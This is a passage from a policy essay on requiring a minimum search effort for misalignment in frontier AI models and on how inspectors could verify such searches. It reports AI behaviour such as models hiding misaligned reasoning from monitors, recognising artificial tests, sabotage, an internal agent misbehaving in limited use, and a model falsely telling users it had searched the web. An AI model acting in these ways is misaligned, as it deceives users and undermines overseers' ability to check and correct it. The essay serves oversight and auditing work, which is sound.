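Repeated attempts are another loophole. A search that detects 80% of cases has a 4.4% chance of a perfect score on one attempt, but a 36% chance of at least one perfect score over ten attempts with new cases. The regulator therefore has to count every attempt and set the pass mark accordingly.

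Finally, a developer could assign its best people to the planted models and hurry through the real one. An effort floor can prevent this by requiring at least as much work on the real model, with the same methods and equally skilled staff. The regulator could also justify the size of the floor by setting it at the effort that had been enough to find the planted cases.

Even then, a high score can't guarantee that a search would catch 80% of real misalignment, because planted faults may differ from natural ones. But a low score is a strong reason to distrust the search.

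### The case for a crude floor

A minimum number of hours would still rule out the most cursory searches. Suppose a developer would have searched for only 10 hours, using methods that find half of the remaining misalignment every 100 hours. Its detection probability would be about 7%. If a floor required 200 hours and the developer wasted three-quarters of them, the remaining 50 would raise that probability to 29%. A developer that wasted all 200 hours would gain nothing, and its report might give people false confidence. That is the strongest reason to add a detection floor later, but developing one will take time, and a minimum number of hours could start sooner.

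The Korean evidence is flawed, but it suggests that extra hours helped most where auditors had been doing the least. This supports setting a crude floor low enough that careful developers already exceed it comfortably. Such a floor would change little for them and give them less reason to treat it as a target.

A floor can also protect staff who ask for more time. An accounting firm that insists on a longer audit may lose the client to a cheaper rival, but a required minimum makes undercutting harder. Alignment researchers can face similar pressure from a launch date. With a floor of 20 business days, a researcher who notices something odd on day eight has 12 more days to investigate it without first having to persuade a manager to delay the launch.

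## How could an outsider check that the search was done?

An outsider can check fairly well that a developer did the search it reported if the developer keeps detailed records and the outsider chooses which ones to examine. Checking that the search was good is harder. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but none of the terms published so far call for both checks.

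Suppose the developer of Model H, the coding agent in the earlier example, reports 800 expert hours and 320,000 transcripts. An inspector has to establish whether the developer spent that effort, whether it searched the model that customers now use, and whether it searched competently. A developer can pass one check and fail another. For example, it might really have spent the 800 hours, but on a version that it retrained a month later.

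| Evidence | What it helps to check | How a developer could fake or pad it | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and run logs | Effort | Generate near-copies; write or edit logs afterwards | Raw logs, sealed on the day |
| Compute records | Effort | Label training or product work as searching | Records of which jobs used which chips |
| Staff interviews | Effort, competence | Coach staff or choose who speaks | Private conversations with people the inspector picks |
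| Model matching | Which model the team searched | Show the inspector a different version from the one customers get | File fingerprints and an ordinary customer account |
| Re-performance | Competence, honest reporting | Offer only tests that repeat well | The stored model, the test code and computing power |
| Whistleblower reports | Anything staff have seen | Frighten staff into silence | A channel that the developer doesn't control |

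### Was the effort spent?

A search produces transcripts and run logs anyway. A run log records when each test started and finished, its settings, and the model version tested. To stop a developer from writing logs later, a regulator could require the developer to send it a fingerprint of each day's files that evening. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. The regulator learns nothing about the files' contents but can later check whether anyone has altered them.

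A sealed log can still contain padding. The inspector should therefore count scenarios as well as transcripts, because 320,000 transcripts from 400 scenarios are a much narrower search than the same number from 40,000.

An outsider could also check the reported number of transcripts against compute records. Under the earlier assumptions, each transcript takes 6 × 10^16 operations, so 320,000 of them take about 1.9 × 10^22. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is roughly 13,000 chip-hours. If the developer's scheduling system shows only 2,000 chip-hours for the search, either the transcripts were much shorter than reported or many of them don't exist. Such records would also have settled much of the argument over OpenAI's 20% compute pledge. But they reveal what else a company is training, so developers will resist handing them over in full. An inspector could instead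 take the totals for jobs labelled as searching and look closely at a random sample of those jobs.

Expert hours leave the least evidence, because software can record that somebody opened a transcript but not whether they thought about it. An inspector can interview team members separately about which leads they followed in the second week and which they dropped. People who didn't do the work will find it hard to give matching answers. If managers told the whole team to log false hours, a whistleblower may be the only source of evidence. If nobody comes forward, that proves little, since staff may not know about the problem or may fear for their jobs.

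### Was it the model that customers use?

Fingerprints work for models too. The developer records the fingerprints of the file it tested and the file it released, and the inspector compares them. The fingerprints may differ for innocent reasons, because companies often compress a model before serving it to customers. The instructions, tools and filters around the model can change its behaviour without changing the file.

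The inspector can partly overcome this by sending the same few hundred prompts to both the stored test version and the product, and comparing the answers. They should access the product through an ordinary customer account, because otherwise the developer could recognise the inspector and send those prompts to the tested version.

An inspector can also test whether a transcript came from the model in question. They feed the recorded conversation into the stored model and calculate how likely the model was to write each word of its recorded answers. The model will usually give lower probabilities to text that somebody made up or that a different model wrote. If 5% of the transcripts were such fakes, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would find it hard to distinguish two versions a week apart in training, and they would need access to the model's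 output probabilities.

If the minimum search requirement also applies to internal use, checking that the searched model matches the released version isn't enough. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught it. An inspector would therefore need a dated list of every version that staff or internal agents could use, with the searches the developer ran on each.

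### Was the search competent?

Re-performance means repeating part of a test to check whether the developer ran it as reported. The inspector should choose which tests to repeat after the developer has sealed its logs, because otherwise the developer could prepare a few that work well.

Models don't give the same answer every time, so the inspector has to compare rates, which can take many runs. Suppose the developer reports that Model H broke a restriction in 1.2% of runs. If the inspector repeats the test 200 times and sees no violations, that doesn't contradict the report, because there is a 9% chance of seeing none even if the rate is exactly 1.2%. With 1,000 runs, the chance would be less than one in 100,000. The inspector can avoid new runs by having trusted people or models regrade the developer's stored transcripts. This could reveal that the original grader was too lenient, but not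 that the scenario was badly designed.

Even bad tests can be reported honestly and give the same results when repeated, so the inspector also has to run some new ones. Developers might tune a model to pass tests they have seen, but the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has piloted a way to prevent this with Google. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. Blind tests with planted faults would measure competence at finding faults even more directly.

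However, inspectors have no agreed standard to apply. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), both companies and evaluators told NPR that evaluation science is far from able to ensure that models behave as intended. An inspector can much more easily recognise a bad search, such as one without any long working sessions, than certify a good one.

### What records must developers keep?

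Measure 10.1 of the EU code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including the results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. They must keep it for at least 10 years, which is long enough for an inspector to compare what a company tested with faults discovered much later.

An effort floor should require developers to keep the transcripts, the test code and the version of the model they tested. Without these, nobody could repeat the search, even if the company had written an accurate account of it. Storage shouldn't be an obstacle. At four bytes per token, 320,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Even a model with two trillion parameters needs only about 4 terabytes per version at two bytes per parameter.

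Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents and information from any company that provides a covered model, whether or not it has signed the code. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so lying about a search could lead to a far larger fine in the EU than in California, where the maximum penalty is $1 million. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can ask for access to source code.

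The Commission could use these strong powers to ask for run logs and compute records, but it would still depend on the company having kept them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are the best public examples of an outsider checking a developer's case about misalignment. METR set out to judge whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning supported its conclusion, not how much effort Anthropic had put into the search. It describes no attempt to count hours or repeat Anthropic's alignment tests.

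The earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Claude Opus 4 was already on sale, so no launch depended on the result. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and samples of data from the alignment assessment. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform during training.

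In one answer on that checklist, Anthropic originally said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The original answer could have been wrong without anyone lying, and an inspector who only collected signed statements would have missed the problem.

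Other answers were harder to test. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic let it contact both volunteers and other staff in private. By the time it published, METR had completed one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies. It also asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report. Anthropic, whose own conduct was in question, said it had received no reports of failures to comply with its safety policy that related to sabotage.

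METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down, so the report's tests would not make it obvious. It also thought that catching planted faults was weak evidence that Anthropic could catch subtler or rarer ones. The exchange improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed 3 and 9.

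The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, was much faster, taking three weeks. METR received the report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and METR submitted its final reviews on 4 March. METR asked more than two dozen questions during the review.

Some of the answers would help an outsider judge the search effort. Anthropic told METR privately that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It had done a basic human review of those tasks, which largely reassured METR. Anthropic also said that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model, but made it slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected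 errors.

METR found another weakness by comparing two public documents. The risk report said that none of 16 surveyed staff thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. According to the model's system card, five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. An inspector should therefore ask for the original survey responses as well as the final tally.

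METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time, though, it said it was unsure about one of the main claims behind that conclusion, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It worried that the model could recognise artificial tests. It also said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed without a major incident. An inspector working before deployment wouldn't have that evidence.

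Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the second review but didn't use it, and the only redaction was a rewording of one minor point. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not veto them. Reviews that developers can suppress are a poor way to enforce a legal minimum, because the public would mostly see the favourable ones.

### What the embedded evaluators can see

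An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a time instead of testing a model from outside. In principle, this could solve many of the access problems that METR faced. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised access similar to an employee's.

The first firm Anthropic appointed was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Faculty may still do honest work, but Accenture would lose something if Anthropic were unhappy with the work.

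The companies also argued with evaluators over who controls the reports. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October, though Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

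OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire is an interpretability company, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab.

| Assessor | Subject | A notable term |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Can't publish what staff say without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
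| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months, far longer than the week or less that evaluators reportedly had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which staff will review some of OpenAI's alignment tests and a large number of past transcripts. Of the four assignments, this one comes closest to checking whether a search was competent. Transluce is taking no payment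 from OpenAI and will state publicly which access requests OpenAI refused.

The assessors still have much less access than employees do, as Transluce itself says. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

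The rule about staff conversations could be a real obstacle to checking effort. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a search reported as 30 days of work took three. Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo proved it another way, such as from run logs. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how that limited its conclusions, but readers might not guess what it was.

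Engineers may also be reluctant to tell an inspector what they know. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said, either to CNBC or publicly, that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other staff have seen contact with evaluators become part of a dispute over a firing, so an inspector who relies on interviews will learn less.

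The larger gap is in the assessors' assignments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that none of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI promised 800 hours of searching before its next release, no assessor would be responsible for checking whether it did them. Adding that job would be fairly easy. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, and "we searched this version for 800 hours" is easier to check than most.

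### Who should inspect?

A developer's own auditors, a paid outside firm or a government body could do the checking.

| Inspector | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Weak, since the developer employs the auditors | High, and familiar with the company's tools | Potentially everything, all year |
| Paid external audit | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | High at a few specialist groups | Whatever the contract allows |
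| Government inspection | Strong towards the company, less so towards politicians | Uneven, since companies pay far more | Whatever the law allows |

Internal auditors are well placed to check effort because they can read the logs every week and notice when a team starts padding them. The EU code expects signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for this kind of assurance. Insiders can also criticise a safety case in writing, as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has done, and METR read that team's critiques. But internal auditors shouldn't report to the executive who sets the launch date, and an outsider should be able to read their work without the company editing it first.

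Illinois will require paid audits from 2028. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission them and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab. These compliance audits compare what a company did with what it promised, so they would work well for a stated number of hours or a list of tests but not for a vague promise. Because the company commissions the audit, it can look for a lenient auditor unless the state restricts the choice.

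Governments can compel a company to cooperate, though those with the legal power to inspect don't always have the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute has experienced testers but tests models by invitation, and it reportedly had no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before release. The European Commission can require access, but its inspectors will need to know what to ask for. American states can sue. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

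The best arrangement is probably the fee-funded one suggested earlier, in which a regulator hires the outside auditors, as long as the regulator also lets them use its power to demand records. Internal auditors would keep the logs in order between visits. The developer would have no say over who inspects it, and the outside auditors would bring skills that few governments have in-house.

### Are there enough inspectors?

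Few people can do this work today. CNBC describes the main evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. The Mother Jones article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

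Checking a search floor needs fewer people than that experience might suggest. Suppose ten developers each release six frontier models a year, and checking the records for each model takes two people two weeks. That is 20 person-days per model and 1,200 for all 60 models, or about six full-time inspectors working 200 days a year. The inspectors needn't be alignment researchers, since a forensic accountant and a data engineer could compare logs with compute records and spot near-copies.

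Judging competence takes specialists. Assigning four of them to each model for 20 business days would take 4,800 person-days a year, or 24 full-time staff. Although that is a small number for a government, it is large for this field. According to the film *The AI Doc*, cited by Tom's Guide, fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety. The figure is hard to check and may well be too low, but if it is even roughly right, 24 inspectors would be more than a tenth of the field. Reuters says companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would make the inspections harder to staff.

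A regulator could start with the record checks, which need skills that already exist, and send its few specialists to inspect a random selection of models. If it inspected one release in four, it would need about six specialists instead of 24. A developer that faked its searches would face a 25% chance of a full inspection on each release, and an 82% chance of at least one over six releases. Whether that deters it depends on the penalty. If the fine were €600 million and an inspection were certain to expose the fake, the expected cost of faking one search would be €150 million.

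## When should the floor apply, and what would it cost?

A floor should probably apply in two steps, with a short search before a company's staff start using a new model and the full amount before public release. Models the company never releases also need regular review. The search costs little compared with training a frontier model. Delay costs far more, so developers will probably care more about when a floor applies than about how many hours it requires.

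| When the floor applies | What a search can still prevent | What testers can search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run continues | Faults that more training would create or strengthen | Training tasks and the latest saved version of the model | The finished model doesn't exist yet |
| Before internal deployment | Damage to the company's own systems | A nearly finished model in a closed environment | Delay can slow the development of later models |
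| Before public release | Harm to customers and the public | The finished model and records of its internal use | Deadline pressure; no cover for internal-only models |
| On a fixed calendar | Further harm from models already in use | Every model in use, released or not | A new model may wait months for its first search |

Companies already test at several of these points. METR found in 2025 that the companies' policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, though mostly to measure capabilities.

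### Should the search be tied to a release?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks release is a bad time to impose new requirements. His post of 27 August 2025, *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, is mainly about when companies should have to disclose information, but he notes that the question of timing applies to other safety rules too. Companies already rush to launch their models, so if a task can block a launch, staff will come under heavy pressure to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers may also waste effort in the scramble.

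He also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment. By the time a model goes on sale, staff have usually been using it for a while, and thieves could already have stolen it. A rule tied to release might encourage people to treat everything before release as safe. It would also not cover a model that the company only uses internally, which would be especially worrying if that model were far more capable than anything on the market.

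Greenblatt would prefer reports quarterly or within about a month of each release. He would add a rule for internal models that are clearly more capable than the public ones and have been in use for some time. This schedule means treating results from an earlier model as evidence about a later one, which he considers acceptable while progress is fairly slow and continuous and a company's safeguards could cope with the models it might build over the next several months.

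That condition looks harder to meet now. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If searches were required on fixed quarterly dates, a model released at a random time would go six and a half weeks on average before its first required search.

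The worry about rushing has some support from inside the industry. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, says in an essay that the sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

But a search has to finish before a release to stop it, whereas a disclosure report can still inform the public a month afterward. This is the main argument for mandatory audits before deployment. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. A company with doubts about its model may launch anyway because it expects a rival to launch first, and a regulator with the power to refuse could prevent that.

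Stopping a release doesn't have to waste all the work on a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to train future models from the same base, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

A time requirement can also reduce the rush that worries Greenblatt. A team can write a poor report overnight, but a minimum of 20 business days would make it take four weeks even if the company wanted to launch sooner. The attack on Hugging Face showed that his objection about internal models is harder to answer.

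### Before a training run continues

OpenAI now favours checks during training, well before deployment. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

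Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI developers can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. But it already writes safety cases before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said older safety frameworks had focused mainly on deploying finished models.

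If a safety case is required before a training run, some of the search must be done beforehand too. Testers can examine the latest saved version of the model and check the training tasks for any that reward bad behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says the guidelines recommend having both AI agents and people review the training data, and tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block training.

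A smaller training run can also serve as a search. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the model behaved. This could reveal a fault before the company used most of its computing power to reinforce it, although a small run might not produce faults that appear only at a larger scale.

The search could then continue during the run. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue or change a run. Suppose testers conduct a two-day search after days 20, 40, 60 and 80 of a 100-day training run. Pausing training for all four would add eight days. If testers instead examined saved copies while training continued, the searches would add no delay, but the company would risk wasting about two days of training whenever testers found a serious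 fault. That risk seems worth taking, as long as containment is strong enough for training to continue safely.

A safety case doesn't by itself set a minimum search effort, because a company can build a tidy argument on a shallow search. OpenAI's guidelines include a written dissent and approval by senior leaders, which should make that harder, but thezvi doubts that even the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants companies to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. A floor for searches during training should include that rule, because good containment will stop most attempts, and a count of only the successful ones could look reassuring even if the model kept trying.

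OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning only. A search at that stage can't replace one before deployment, since later training may change the model.

### Before staff use the model

OpenAI has made its rules for internal use of its models stricter. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its assessment of systemic risks to publicly deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved to external use.

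Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further and require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally. He also proposes a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model can help develop its successors. Anthropic has started a voluntary wait of 14 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A search of 20 business days would fit easily within Amodei's proposed wait and add no further delay to work on the next model, but it would not fit within Anthropic's 14 days, which contain only 10 business days.

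Delays before internal use can add up from one model to the next. Suppose a developer needs 12 weeks of work with each new model to build the next one. If staff must wait four weeks before using each model, the cycle grows to 16 weeks, and the developer builds 3.25 models a year instead of 4.33. If the four-week wait applies only before public release, the cycle stays at 12 weeks and each model reaches customers four weeks later. The loss from an internal wait would be smaller in practice, because staff could keep working with the previous model. Someone who wants AI development to slow down, as Amodei does, may not consider the delay a loss.

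It is also hard to decide when internal deployment starts. A researcher might try a half-trained model on one task months before the rest of the company sees it. The floor could apply when a model gets access to live company systems or when people outside a small testing group start using it. An inspector could check both against access records.

These problems favour a short search before internal use, aimed at harms that the company couldn't undo. It could be a week-long version of Anthropic's 24-hour check. A quarterly review could then cover any model that stays inside the company.

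### How much would the delay cost?

Waiting twenty business days after finishing a model could use up much of a developer's lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median time at the top of its capability index was about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. A four-week wait would eliminate 57% of a seven-week lead and all of a lead shorter than four weeks. If OpenAI had held GPT-6 Astra back for four weeks in September 2026, Anthropic would have released Claude Opus 5.5 first.

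This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that no testing overlaps with other work. Suppose testers begin on a nearly finished version and need only the last 10 business days on the final version. If the developer would otherwise have released the final version immediately, the delay is two weeks, or 29% of a seven-week lead.

The direct cost is much smaller. Suppose the developer of Model H, the coding agent in the earlier examples, used 10^26 operations to train it. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and $2 per chip-hour, the training compute cost about $140 million. Model H's floor reserves 0.16% of that, or about $220,000, for searching. If experts cost $500 an hour, 800 hours of their time add $400,000. The total of $620,000 is less than 0.5% of the training compute cost. This excludes the cost of building tools and running a pilot, and an outside audit could add $1 million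 or more.

If Model H would bring in only $1 million of extra profit a week, waiting four weeks would cost $4 million, over six times as much as the search. At $30 million a week, the delay would cost $120 million. The developer might recover some of that profit later if Model H's successor is also delayed and Model H stays on sale for longer. Hiring more testers would still be worthwhile if they could shorten the wait.

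The total time therefore depends heavily on how much the stages overlap. Model H's floor requires 30 business days of testing and a pilot of 30 business days, which would take 12 weeks if run one after the other. They would take seven weeks if the developer did one week of tests before internal use and the rest during the pilot.

Developers have recently accepted delays of this length. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause came at "a real competitive cost". These cases show that large developers can survive delays of several weeks, but both delays were partly for security work, so they don't show the burden of searching alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI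 puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) says OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers, but this figure doesn't measure that burden either.

### When only some developers have to wait

A delay hurts a developer more if its rivals don't face the same one. Suppose developers A and B each release a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks apart, and each new model overtakes the other developer's. Each leads for seven weeks in every 14. If only A has to wait four weeks, A leads for three weeks and B leads for 11. If both have to wait, each leads for seven weeks again. Customers get every model four weeks later, but neither developer gains by searching less than the other.

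This helps explain why some developers are asking for common rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities. In November, OpenAI argued that shared standards would stop more cautious developers from falling behind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. But a floor written by the largest companies could favor them over their competitors. Asianet Newsable reports that critics of Amodei's September essay raised this concern about tighter regulation.

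A national floor could cover any model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it, but not a model that a foreign company or government used only at home. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single four-week delay would use up 8% to 15% of that lead, and repeated delays in building successors could use up more.

Even a floor that applied to all developers wouldn't make them eager to find misalignment, because a developer that found a serious fault would still fall behind one that found nothing.

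### Small developers, minor updates and urgent fixes

A fixed number of hours is hardest on small companies. The $400,000 of expert time for Model H would be a minor expense for its developer, but it would add 40% to the costs of a startup that spent $1 million adapting an existing model. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, argues that many proposed transparency rules would bring users little benefit while making it harder for startups to compete with larger companies. The article appeared on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and so has a stake in the answer. His point about costs is still reasonable and would apply to an effort floor that covered every developer.

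Capability is a better basis for an exemption than company size, since a small company could release a dangerous model. A startup that builds on a model its original developer has already searched for misalignment could rely on most of that work, but it would need to test whatever it had changed, including any new tools that let the model act with less supervision.

Frequent updates need a similar rule. A developer that changes a model's tone every week can't run a 20-day search each time. It could repeat a fixed set of tests after each minor update and do another full search once the combined changes were large enough. The developer should compare each version with the last one it searched in full, to prevent the gradual drift possible under the EU code's exemption for similarly safe models. A new integration could also trigger a search, even if the model hasn't been retrained. According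 to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI already has to revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

Urgent safety fixes should not have to wait for a full search. If a released model has started deleting customers' files, a 20-business-day search of the repaired version would leave the faulty one running for another four weeks. The developer can often switch off a tool or return to an earlier, fully searched version, and neither step should require a new search. If it has to retrain the model, it could release the repair after a short set of tests and complete the full search within 20 business days. To stop companies from presenting upgrades as repairs, this exception should cover only changes that give the model no significant new capabilities or permissions.

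### Counting limited use towards the floor

A developer could also release a model in stages and count closely monitored use by a small group as part of the search. This would shorten the wait and might find faults that testers missed.

OpenAI had such a case in July 2026. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, recounts that an internal model designed to work autonomously caused enough trouble in limited use that the company took it offline and built new safeguards. Replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved during that use gave OpenAI a realistic test of the safeguards. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity.

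Thezvi warns that this approach works only if developers find the underlying cause of each incident. If they only patch symptoms, a more capable model may find ways around the patches. A pilot should therefore count towards the floor only if the developer investigates any problems found during it, and a serious incident should restart the required period.

Evidence from real use can also correct misleading test results. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, but they poorly predicted how often each would misbehave in practice.

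The drawback of searching during a pilot is that the model can do real harm. Testers can let a fault occur as often as they need to in a closed environment, but in a pilot each occurrence affects somebody's work. Suppose a company stops the pilot at the first fault it notices. If its monitor catches every fault, the fault will have happened once. If the monitor misses half the cases, the fault will have happened twice on average by the time it is noticed, however rare it is. Two badly edited files might be acceptable in order to find a problem, but two thefts of the model's weights would not.

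Simulation can reduce the need for such risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method that takes real, anonymised conversations with an older model and regenerates the next response with the new model. OpenAI tested it on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. When a type of misbehaviour became significantly more or less common between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. According to the researchers, it would also have caught GPT-5.1 using its browser as a calculator while telling users that it had searched the web.

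Having the model write a new response in an old conversation is much safer than live use, but it can't show everything that would happen if the model spent eight hours changing files on a customer's server. Small developers may also have too few past conversations to use the method well. A pilot is useful for these long sessions and could count for up to half of the testing period, provided the monitor can pause the model and the company can undo its actions. Tests for irreversible harms should come first, in a closed environment.
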